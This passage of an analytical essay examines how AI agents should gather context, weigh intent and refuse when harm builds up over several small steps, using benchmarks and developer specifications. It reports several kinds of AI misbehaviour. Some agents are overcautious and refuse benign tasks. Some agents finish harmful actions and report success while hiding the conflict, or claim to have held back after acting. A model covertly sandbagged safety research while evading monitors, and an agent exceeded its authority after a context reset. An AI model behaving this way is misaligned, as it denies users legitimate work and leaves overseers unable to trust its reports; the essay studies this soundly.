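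Pooling wouldn't help with a downloadable model run on a private machine, because no provider would have records of its use. If the stalker ran the suspicious steps there, a commercial provider might see only two or three look-ups of public information by a new customer, and it would have no good reason to refuse them.

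## How much should an agent find out before it acts?

Nobody has worked out exactly how much an agent should find out before it acts, but researchers have measured the harm it does when it finds out too little. In one test, an agent did harm in 88% of the runs in which it left a relevant email unopened, and in 14% of those in which it read the email. Finding a decisive fact isn't always enough, because agents often go ahead anyway. And if the missing fact is the user's real purpose, it may not be written down anywhere.

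### Three ways to get context

An agent can read what is already at hand, ask the user, or check a claim with someone else.

| | Time | Privacy | Annoyance | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Usually seconds per page | The agent may read about people who have nothing to do with the task | Little, unless the user objects to the reading | Facts on record, but seldom a motive |
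| Asking the user | As long as the user takes to reply | The user has to explain themselves | Grows with every question | What an honest user wants |
| Checking with someone else | Minutes to weeks | An outsider learns about the request, or the user hands over documents | High for the user, and some for the person who has to answer | Whether a claim about identity, employment or permission is true |

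In the stalking example, the adviser's mailbox might contain a contract with the client, which would support the adviser's story. If the agent asks the adviser instead, it gets an explanation that a stalker could also give. The person whose day the agent is reconstructing could confirm or deny the story, but contacting her would reveal the user's request. A subagent has even fewer options, since it may only be able to ask an orchestrator that doesn't have the answer.

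### Facts on the agent's path and off it

Zhou and colleagues built SEAM, the source of the hot-tub example, to test whether computer-use agents connect facts from different screens. These agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In each task, the agent reads a colleague's request in a webmail program, follows a link to a service such as a spa or a school office, fills in a form and confirms it. The site's server log records which pages the agent opened and what it confirmed, so nobody has to judge the outcome.

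The benchmark has 150 conflicts between a fact about a person and a fact about an item, such as drug interactions or expired consent. Each conflict comes in four versions. In three of them, the agent comes across the fact about the person while doing the task, either in the site's records or in the email containing the request. In the fourth, the fact is in a separate email that the task doesn't require the agent to open.

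When the fact was on the path, general-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi carried out the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. They also completed at least 91.8% of the benign twins, so they could do the work and weren't refusing at random. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but they completed only 24.2% to 83.6% of the benign twins.

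The researchers ran the off-path version on three DeepSeek configurations only.

| | Harmful, fact on path | Opened the extra email | Harmful, fact off path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high reasoning effort | 51.9% | 6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, with reasoning | 15.2% | 48% | 14% if it opened the email, 88% if it didn't |

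The first two almost never opened the email. The second opened it in nine runs and stopped in eight of them. The third opened it about half the time, and its two figures combine to a harm rate of roughly 52%.

Reading the fact probably explains most of the gap between 14% and 88%. The agent chose when to look, so it may have looked in the runs where it was already being careful. But when the same agent came to the fact in every run as part of the task, it did harm in 15.2% of runs, almost the same as the 14% when it chose to look.

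The agents were less clearly at fault for not looking. Nothing in the task pointed to the extra email, and a human assistant might not have opened it either. Zhou and colleagues exclude these runs from their main results. Nobody has published off-path results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, so those models' low harm rates may not hold when they have to look for the fact.

### Seeing the fact and going ahead

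An agent that never opens the email has failed to look. When the decisive page was on the path, the general-purpose models reached it in at least 99.3% of runs, so their failures came after that point.

To find out where, Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning turned on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks but for 9% to 15% of the benign twins. Yet when they acted as agents on the same pages, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to 81% to 89% of those. In most of its harmful runs, the 1017 model wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking. It then usually reported success without mentioning the problem.

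The test setup may have caused part of this by making the agents forget. They could see the current screen and the two before it, and they kept their earlier replies and actions but not their earlier reasoning. An agent could therefore notice a conflict in the email and forget it by the final click. In another experiment, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the last page and asked whether to go ahead. It said "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the site's record on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact several screens earlier. This matters for aggregate harm because most of the evidence is in earlier steps.

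When the researchers added a one-sentence reminder to check the screen for anything that would make the action unsafe, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harmful actions fell by about 22 percentage points, with or without reasoning. Completion of the benign twins fell by only 3 to 5 points, so the agent had become better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones as well as more cautious. But it still did harm in 28% of runs with reasoning and 56% without.

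Claude Opus 5.5 did no harm on the path but had the opposite problem of sometimes being too cautious. It stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of the harmful tasks, but it also raised a concern and stopped in 16.0% of the benign twins, even though it had read the right pages in both cases.

### Knowing when to hold back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of reasons for holding back. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment that makes acting wrong. The change might remove a necessary detail, break a tool or make two records contradict each other. The agent passes this second task if it openly refuses or asks for clarification without first taking the critical action.

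An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but on only 59.1% of those where they shouldn't.

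In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to hold back on these pairs, a tool result had already shown them the problem. As in SEAM's on-path tasks, most had seen the problem and acted anyway. The hardest category was conflicting evidence, with an average score of 28%. It also most resembles SEAM, because the agent has to compare facts from different places.

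Some agents found the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back. Agents also refused about as often when a task would change something (63.0%) as when it only called for a report (62.0%), although checking first matters much more before an action that nobody can undo.

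The benchmark has some weaknesses. A language model generated the tasks, though three reviewers each approved at least 94% of a sample. Each model attempted each task only once, and the newest models tested, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, already have successors. The tasks also mostly test whether an agent is careful when it works for an honest user, so a high score would not show that it can resist a user who lies.

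Liu and colleagues also describe a framework by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a software checkpoint blocks a tool call if the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks for clarification, makes a limited check or hands the decision to someone else.

### What a question can settle

A question to the user is most useful when the request is unclear and the user is honest. Information theory measures this as information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. If G is the user's goal and A is the answer, the expected gain is

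IG = H(G) − H(G | A),

where H(G) is the uncertainty about the goal before the answer and H(G | A) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room for Lee, and two equally likely people in the office have that name. The uncertainty is one bit, and an honest answer removes all of it. Now suppose the agent asks why somebody wants a list of public facts about a private person. If the stalker and the adviser give the same answer equally often, the gain is zero.

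Researchers who build agents that ask questions try to limit how many they ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the model that decides whether to ask is told that it may ask one short question about the user's intent, but may not repeat a question or ask about anything the agent's tools could retrieve. The agent is therefore expected to look for information itself before asking, which spares the user some interruptions but gives the agent a reason to read more.

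For safety, the hard part is deciding which uncertainties matter. One set of instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tells a model to answer clearly safe requests, refuse clearly harmful ones, and ask a question only when the answer could change whether it should help. According to the paper's title, system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. SEAM's one-sentence reminder did better than that, perhaps because the evidence was already on the agent's screens.

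*SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification under which a model should read requests in good faith and, when one is truly ambiguous, should often ask a question instead of guessing. Under the specification, good faith also means that a model should not adopt a strained reading of a request to justify help that the plain meaning would rule out.

Agents seem to give more weight to what the user tells them than to what they read. When the user's instruction included a one-sentence warning about the hazard, the DeepSeek models in SEAM carried out the harm in 0.9% to 17.0% of runs. When the same sentence appeared in an email on the screen instead, they did so in 7.4% to 58.3%. If an agent asks the user a question, an honest answer is therefore likely to affect what it does, but a false answer may affect it just as much.

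### Believing what nobody can check

Most people who explain why they want something are probably telling the truth. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the kind of look-ups that the stalker wants, and 10 of them are stalkers (the numbers are invented). An agent that believes everyone will help those 10 stalkers, but if it believes no one, it will turn away 990 honest people. How to weigh these errors depends on how bad the harm would be, and developers' rules try to take that into account.

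One argument for taking an explanation at face value is that an agent could be excused for acting sensibly on what it was told, even if that was a lie. If someone lies to a locksmith to get into another person's house, and the locksmith had no reason to doubt the story, most of the blame belongs to the liar. Taking explanations at face value also spares honest users an interrogation, and it doesn't favour people who happen to have the right documents.

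But shifting the blame to the liar doesn't help the victim, who never agreed to the risk. Zhou and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting an agent to check before it confirms a dangerous booking. Blame also deters a liar only if someone can identify them, which is hard with an anonymous account.

The other difficulty is that users learn which explanations work, and a policy that depends on their not knowing will then fail. Suppose half of the 990 honest people mention safety work, and all 10 stalkers do so because they have heard that it helps. Then 505 people give the explanation and 10 of them are stalkers, which is 2% instead of the original 1%, so the explanation has become weak evidence against the person who gives it.

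Suppose the company instead accepts only a credential that it can check, which 40% of the honest people have and one stalker manages to fake. Of the 397 people with a credential, one is a stalker, or about 0.25%. That is a big improvement for anyone who can prove who they are. But if the agent refuses everyone without a credential, it turns away 594 honest people along with the other nine stalkers. Relying on hard-to-fake signals therefore shifts much of the burden to honest people without credentials, such as a worried person checking their own exposure without a professional adviser.

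Current models don't handle unproven claims consistently. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added unverifiable claims of authority to requests from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and tested four small open-weight models on the results. The models refused more often, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French. The paper suggests that the requests already resembled what the models had learned to refuse, and that adding the claim was enough to trigger a refusal. An honest professional who explains the context may therefore get less help than one who says nothing. Yet Talos found attackers whose claims worked.

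### Access for people who prove who they are

AI companies now check the identity of some users before loosening restrictions for them, mainly in computer security, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company reorganised in October 2026, has three levels:

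- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The target for a decision is two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems to test their defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
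- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target date.

The evidence Anthropic asks for at the second level is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a security flaw. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

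OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that need to do more advanced testing. Even after approval, the reduced restrictions apply only once someone turns them on. By late November 2026, Blue no longer reduced refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and users needed Red for that.

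The two levels can differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary restrictions and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work and available through Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made little difference, which shows that the model's training caused most of these refusals. Blue isn't meant for those techniques, so the small change doesn't show that it fails at its own job.

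Google runs a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as open to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that vetted defenders in the programme can use Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's checks to the rules that require banks to know their customers. A bank verifies who owns an account, learns the customer's normal activity, and looks more closely at risky customers. The comparison is useful because banks keep monitoring customers after verifying their identity. AI companies need to do the same, since a verified tester may still attack a system without permission, or a thief may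 take over the tester's account. Anthropic therefore usually requires members to let it keep their data for monitoring, and OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September 2026.

Checking identities also makes it easier to connect steps, because getting several accounts through review takes an attacker more work than opening several anonymous ones. But the agent still knows only who is asking, not what a particular step is for or whether a system's owner has agreed to a test.

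The programmes will exclude some legitimate users. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists reasons why an organisation may not qualify, including the legal environment it works in, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. The programmes also cover only security work, so they would do little for the safety adviser, who needs ordinary searches about a person.

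### The case against an inquisitive agent

Neither SEAM nor AgentAbstain lowers an agent's score for opening a page it didn't need, so an agent could read everything it had access to and still do well if it finished the task. SEAM limits each run to 40 steps, but most tasks need only 10 to 12. SEAM's people and mailboxes are also fictional. In a real office, the email that would have prevented the harm contains a colleague's or client's medical details, and the agent can't know the email is relevant until it opens it. To find one such email, it might have to read many others that have nothing to do with the booking.

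Someone who asks an agent to book a spa session has given it a reason to open the request and the booking page, but not obviously a reason to search the rest of the mailbox. The people in those other emails haven't agreed to a search, and the user may not have either. If the agent mentions what it found, it may tell the user something confidential. It may also create the kind of profile of someone that privacy scholars worry about. Each extra page the agent reads could also contain an injected instruction.

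Investigating the user is even more intrusive. An agent could look for the adviser's contract before agreeing to the look-ups, but it would then be reading a client's confidential papers because it suspected the adviser of lying. Most of the people it investigated this way would be innocent.

Delay is easier to measure, although published tests don't separate time spent gathering facts from other causes of delay. In SEAM, Claude Opus 5 completed 65.5% of the benign twins without extended reasoning and 41.8% at high effort, where it left about a third of them unfinished. The completion rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 83.6% at low effort to 24.2% at high effort, mostly because it ran out of steps. Higher effort prevented only a little more harm, since both models already did harm in less than 4% of runs.

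Questions also add up when an orchestrator divides a job. If it hands out 30 steps and the agents ask about one in five, the user has to answer six questions about work they had delegated. If the job runs overnight, an unanswered question can hold up every step that depends on it until morning.

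## On what grounds should an agent refuse, and what can it do short of refusing?

An agent has good grounds to refuse when the harm a refusal would probably prevent outweighs the harm of turning away an honest user. Developers' published rules broadly fit this comparison but give little guidance on harm that builds up over several small steps. In such cases, suspicion usually grows gradually, so an agent often has reason to ask a question or pause for approval before it has reason to refuse.

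### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, but accepts that rules work better when mistakes would have severe consequences, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Splitting a task is a form of manipulation, so the second reason may apply here. But a rule against it would be hard to write, because a rule has to name something that an agent can recognise, and each of the stalker's look-ups is ordinary on its own.

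Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for acts that nobody asked for than for acts that follow an instruction, and it treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that somebody else freely chooses to do with Claude's help. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught the burglar in a lockpicking class. Both distinctions favor leniency for the stalker's look-ups, because the user asked for them and the stalker would do the harm. The first would no longer do so if the user asked for a single fact and the agent volunteered the rest of the timetable. The second doesn't favor leniency in SEAM's hot-tub example, because the agent would confirm the dangerous booking itself.

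Claude then has to weigh the possible harm against the benefits. The factors include how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for the request, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented. Claude should also consider how directly it would contribute to the harm, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and any signs of bad intent in the conversation.

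The factor of whether information is already available can mislead an agent that applies it to one step at a time. Anyone could find each fact about the stalker's victim, so each look-up seems to add very little. But the agent is gathering those facts in one place, and it will only notice what that adds if it considers the look-ups together.

Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would work best across that group. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but it can help with some low-risk tasks even if most senders have bad intentions. When a task is split across several requests, the answer depends on which group the agent imagines. Many people might ask for one public fact about somebody, but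 far fewer would go on to ask for everything needed to reconstruct that person's day. Once the requests add up to that, the agent should be considering the smaller group.

Askell and colleagues also point out that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use its models have their own. They add that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. An agent asked to take one small step can therefore help in doubtful cases, relying partly on these other safeguards. The safeguards are weaker against an attack spread over several companies, because each company may see too little of it to act.

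The constitution comes closest to addressing aggregate harm in a passage about illegitimate seizures of power. These have historically needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse its part as one of those "many hands". But unlike a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, an agent formatting a worksheet may not know what its work is for. The constitution doesn't explain how Claude should add up weak signs of harm over many steps, or how much it should infer about a whole job from one part of it.

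### OpenAI's Model Spec and Microsoft's draft

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on ranked rules. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model follows instructions from users and developers unless they fall into certain categories, such as illicit behaviour. Those call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps as far as it safely can. The model should not facilitate illicit behaviour, either by giving instructions or by using tools, and it may withhold help it would otherwise give if a user reveals an illicit purpose. This is useful when the purpose appears in the conversation, but the stalker can leave it out.

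OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. Together, these changes could justify refusing because of a session's history, since misuse of a nearly finished timetable is foreseeable. But a safety adviser's use of the timetable is also foreseeable, and foreseeability alone doesn't determine how likely a harm must be before the model should stop.

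*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Spec with the old and describes an added rule that a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An orchestrator that split a forbidden task among its subagents would break this rule, but a subagent that received one harmless piece would not. The rule therefore helps only if the orchestrator is a model that follows the Spec.

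OpenAI added principles for agents to the Spec in September 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. An agent should stay within the scope of work the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and disclose irreversible ones. Controlling side effects used to be a root-level principle, which users cannot override. In the new version it is a user-level principle, which they can explicitly waive. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

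A user can reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but aggregate harm often falls on someone else, such as the spa client or the person in the timetable, whose protection the user has no right to waive. The root-level rules on harm matter more for these people. Mowshowitz finds that these rules now put more emphasis on exposing private personal information, but it is unclear whether a timetable counts as private if every fact in it is public. None of these provisions deals directly with harm that no single step causes on its own. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

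Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

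These priorities should make an agent easier to stop and less likely to do harm by working around an obstacle. They don't solve the problem of aggregate harm, because every step may comply with the rules and the human in control may be the attacker.

### When expected harm outweighs the cost

The comparison behind much of this guidance is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the user has a harmful purpose, H the harm that a refusal would prevent if so, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate user. An agent that wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible should refuse when

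p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H gives

p / (1 − p) > C / H.

The left side is the odds that the purpose is harmful. If the harm is 100 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the agent should refuse once the odds exceed 1 to 100.

The stalker case illustrates this, with invented numbers. The chance that the user is a stalker is 1 in 10,000 before the first look-up, and each look-up triples the odds. The table gives both sides of the comparison in units of C.

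| Look-up | Chance of a harmful purpose | Expected harm if H = 100 × C | Expected harm if H = 10 × C | Expected cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.37 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 6.8% | 6.80 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 17.9% | 17.9 | 1.79 | 0.82 |

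The expected harm first exceeds the loss from refusing at the fifth look-up if H is 100 times C, and at the seventh if H is only 10 times C. So if the timetable takes six look-ups, an agent that uses the lower ratio never refuses.

The agent is still very unsure of a user's intent when it reaches the rule's threshold for refusing. At the fifth look-up, there are about 41 honest users for every stalker, and under the rule, the agent should refuse them all because the harm to one victim would be so much worse than the refusals. At the seventh, there are between four and five honest users for every stalker. Anyone who thinks an agent should refuse only when it is fairly confident of bad intent has to reject this rule or believe that H is much closer to C.

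H is the harm that the refusal would prevent, which can be much less than the harm the user intends. If the stalker can easily get the remaining facts elsewhere, refusing prevents little harm. H can also change during the sequence. It stays high if the stalker needs the last fact to use the timetable, but it falls if they can already guess the rest.

### Why the steps are not independent evidence

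The example assumes that each look-up triples the odds whatever came before it. Real steps are seldom so independent. Somebody who has asked for two facts about a person's routine is fairly likely to ask for a third, whether they are a stalker or an adviser, so the third request reveals less than the first one did. The correct multiplier for each step is

P(this step | the earlier steps, harmful purpose) / P(this step | the earlier steps, legitimate purpose).

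Suppose the first look-up triples the odds, but each later one multiplies them by only 1.5 once the agent allows for what it has already seen. If H is 100 times C, the agent then reaches the threshold for refusing at the tenth look-up instead of the fifth. If H is 10 times C, it reaches the threshold at the sixteenth. An agent that treated the look-ups as independent would refuse far too early.

The error can also go the other way, because two facts may mean little separately but a good deal together. The second should then raise the odds by more than it would alone. If the adviser's sequence of steps is identical to the stalker's, the agent can judge only by the proportion of stalkers among people who compile such timetables, which it is unlikely to know.

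An agent can use the rule to check a decision but, for these reasons, not to calculate one. An agent that refuses at the first look-up, for example, would have to believe that stalkers are far more common than 1 in 10,000 or that a mistaken refusal does almost no harm.

### Should the agent judge the whole or only its own step?

One view is that an agent should judge only the step in front of it and leave patterns to monitors, employers and providers, who see more than it does and can compare records, hear the user's side and correct mistakes. An agent that guesses at a larger plan may imagine one that doesn't exist, and narrow, unexplained tasks are normal in delegated work. Its mistakes also affect more people than a clerk's would, because a model that wrongly suspects one customer will turn away every customer in the same position.

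OpenAI has some sympathy with this view. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against letting models decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. The October version of the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this substitutes the model's judgement for the person's. That passage is mainly about a user's own interests, but an agent makes a similar mistake when it invents a sinister purpose for an ordinary request.

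On the other view, the agent should act on its best estimate of what the whole job is. Steps that are each permitted can add up to a forbidden job, and those who could see more than the agent may not be looking, or may act too late, as Anthropic did for some targets of the 2025 espionage campaign. Askell and colleagues' preference for judgement over rules supports this view. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also moves partway towards it by calling for good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address.

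Much of this disagreement is about how much the agent knows, and the decision rule supports each view in different circumstances. When a subagent receives a single look-up, the odds of a harmful purpose are still close to where they started, so it should help. An agent that has run the first four look-ups has much stronger evidence, which it should not ignore, since others might not act on it in time. It seems reasonable to expect an agent to judge everything it has already read, but to be slow to assume a harmful purpose behind a step that arrives alone.

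People still disagree about how far the agent should rely on others to prevent harm. If a monitor would stop nine out of ten stalkers, the agent's refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm. In the invented example, that lowers H from 100 times C to 10 times C and postpones the refusal from the fifth look-up to the seventh. Refusing later is sensible if the monitor exists and works. But the company might loosen its monitor because it expects the agent to refuse, and then both would step in too late. A developer can avoid this by measuring what each safeguard catches when the other is in place, but an agent can't do that in the middle of a task.

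### Pausing for approval

An agent that is unsure can do something less drastic than refuse. Suppose a pause for approval costs an honest user c and stops a share f of harmful users. Pausing is then better than going ahead when

p × f × H > (1 − p) × c,

and refusing is better than pausing when

p × (1 − f) × H > (1 − p) × (C − c).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pause is a twentieth as disruptive as a refusal and stops 30% of stalkers. If H is 100 times C and each look-up triples the odds, the agent should go ahead with the first two look-ups, pause at the third or fourth, and refuse at the fifth. If H is 10 times C, it should pause at the fifth or sixth and refuse at the seventh. Because a pause is less disruptive, it is worth using earlier, when the evidence is still too weak to justify a refusal.

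The value of f depends mostly on who gives the approval. Asking the user to confirm stops almost nobody with a harmful purpose, since a stalker, for example, will approve their own request. It can still prevent accidents. In the hot-tub example, the colleague who made the booking would probably cancel it on learning that the client was pregnant. To stop a dishonest user, the approval has to come from somebody else, such as a manager or the person whose information the agent is collecting.

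Askell and colleagues advise Claude to be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. On long tasks, they want it to look for ways to avoid unnecessary waiting, such as making its choices easy to reverse and continuing with other work in the meantime.

### Doing part of the task

An agent can also do the part of a task that it has no reason to doubt. It could tell the safety adviser which kinds of public record expose a person's routine, and how to get them removed, without compiling the timetable. That would meet much of the adviser's need and be of little use to a stalker. Mowshowitz reports that, under the October Model Spec, a model should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives, which allows for this kind of answer.

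Partial help is riskier when the user is collecting parts. The Russian-speaking operator in OpenAI's 2025 report asked for components when the models refused to provide the whole program. An agent that refuses to provide the finished product but supplies most of its pieces may prevent very little. Any part it supplies should therefore be useful by itself to an honest person, and preferably much less useful to someone trying to assemble the whole.

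The agent must also make clear what it left out. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to help with part of a task or suggest a safer route, but say it should not quietly do something different from what the user asked for.

### Asking for fresh authorisation

Sometimes the original permission no longer covers what the agent is doing. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but devise workarounds that exceed their authority. Soto proposes that an outside system should reauthorise the work whenever the task changes materially, so that an agent driven to finish doesn't decide for itself whether a new action is allowed.

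A change of task can also happen by accident. Agents on long jobs sometimes run out of room for their history, and the software then clears it or replaces it with a summary. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, argues that the system should treat the next turn as a new session for permissions and reload both the task and its limits before the agent uses another tool. Zava quotes an October 2026 OpenAI incident report about an agent whose context reset during a task. The agent then pursued an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them.

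An agent that loses the history can also lose its grounds for suspicion. OpenAI noted in its 2025 Spec that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An agent that had reached the fourth look-up might then treat the fifth as the first. Any system that reloads the agent's permissions should probably also reload a short record of the agent's concerns.

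A check for changed tasks could easily miss the stalker, because the fifth look-up is the same kind of action as the first. Here it is better to check what the look-ups have revealed together. For example, the system could ask for fresh authorisation once the agent's notes describe most of a private person's day. A model would have to read the notes to detect this, since a list of permitted tools and actions wouldn't show the change.

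### Reporting a concern

An agent that goes ahead with a step can still record its concerns. A subagent might return its result with a note that the information could help somebody follow a private person. The note would be little inconvenience to an honest user. If several subagents add similar notes, the orchestrator or a stateful monitor gets evidence that no single subagent had. Adding a note is probably the most useful option for an agent that sees only one step, provided somebody reads the notes and agents don't attach them to every result, which would soon make them worthless.

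It also matters who receives the report. Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns in the conversation, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. For now, they essentially rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders, because they don't think Claude's judgement is good enough and a mistake could do serious damage. With 41 honest users for every stalker, an agent that called the police at the fifth look-up would nearly always be accusing an innocent person. Notifying the deployer or provider is easier to justify, although it still exposes the user to more scrutiny.

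### What a late refusal leaves done

A refusal prevents only what the agent has not yet done. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) distinguish immediate refusals, which come right after an agent reads the task, from delayed ones, which come after at least one tool call. They gave four models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and padded the agents' context with up to 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of irrelevant or loosely related text.

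Agents delayed their refusal in only a small percentage of the refused tasks, but the proportion rose with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that the delay may occur because the tools have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, an agent may gather information for a harmful purpose by running a search, and then refuse to post the result on social media.

In AgentHarm's scoring, a task can count as refused and still earn credit for the harmful steps the agent completed first. A refusal rate can therefore make an agent look safer than it was, so a tester would also need to know what the agent had already done in each refused run.

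The refusal rates were unstable. As the added text grew, GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract gives Grok's final rate as about 10%, but the results section gives it as about half the starting rate. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with safety training. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long contexts.

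These tasks were presented whole, so the agent could have recognised the harm in the first message, and by refusing late it missed its best chance. When a task is split, the agent may have nothing to refuse at first. A delayed refusal is then the best available outcome, and it can still prevent the main harm if it comes before the harm window opens.

The effects of stopping partway through a task vary a lot. An agent that refuses the stalker's fifth look-up has already handed over the results of four, and it can't take them back. In other jobs the unfinished state is the problem, as when agents in AgentAbstain cancelled a flight too soon. An agent can reduce both kinds of damage by checking for conflicts early and leaving irreversible actions until last. When it stops, it should report exactly what it has done and what remains. It should usually ask before undoing anything, because the reversal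 would be another action that nobody requested.

### Why a refusal should be open

An agent with doubts could also pretend to cooperate and do the work badly. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. It completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks that OpenAI framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

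The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, some of which were reasonable. Part of the work involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such tasks openly. But it didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

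Secretly doing a task badly is worse than refusing it, even when the agent's doubts are justified. A user who is openly refused can explain the request, go to somebody else or complain, but one who is given bad work without being told may rely on it. Suppose an agent mistook the safety adviser for a stalker and secretly left out half of what it found. The adviser would tell the client that strangers could learn little about her day, and she might take fewer precautions.

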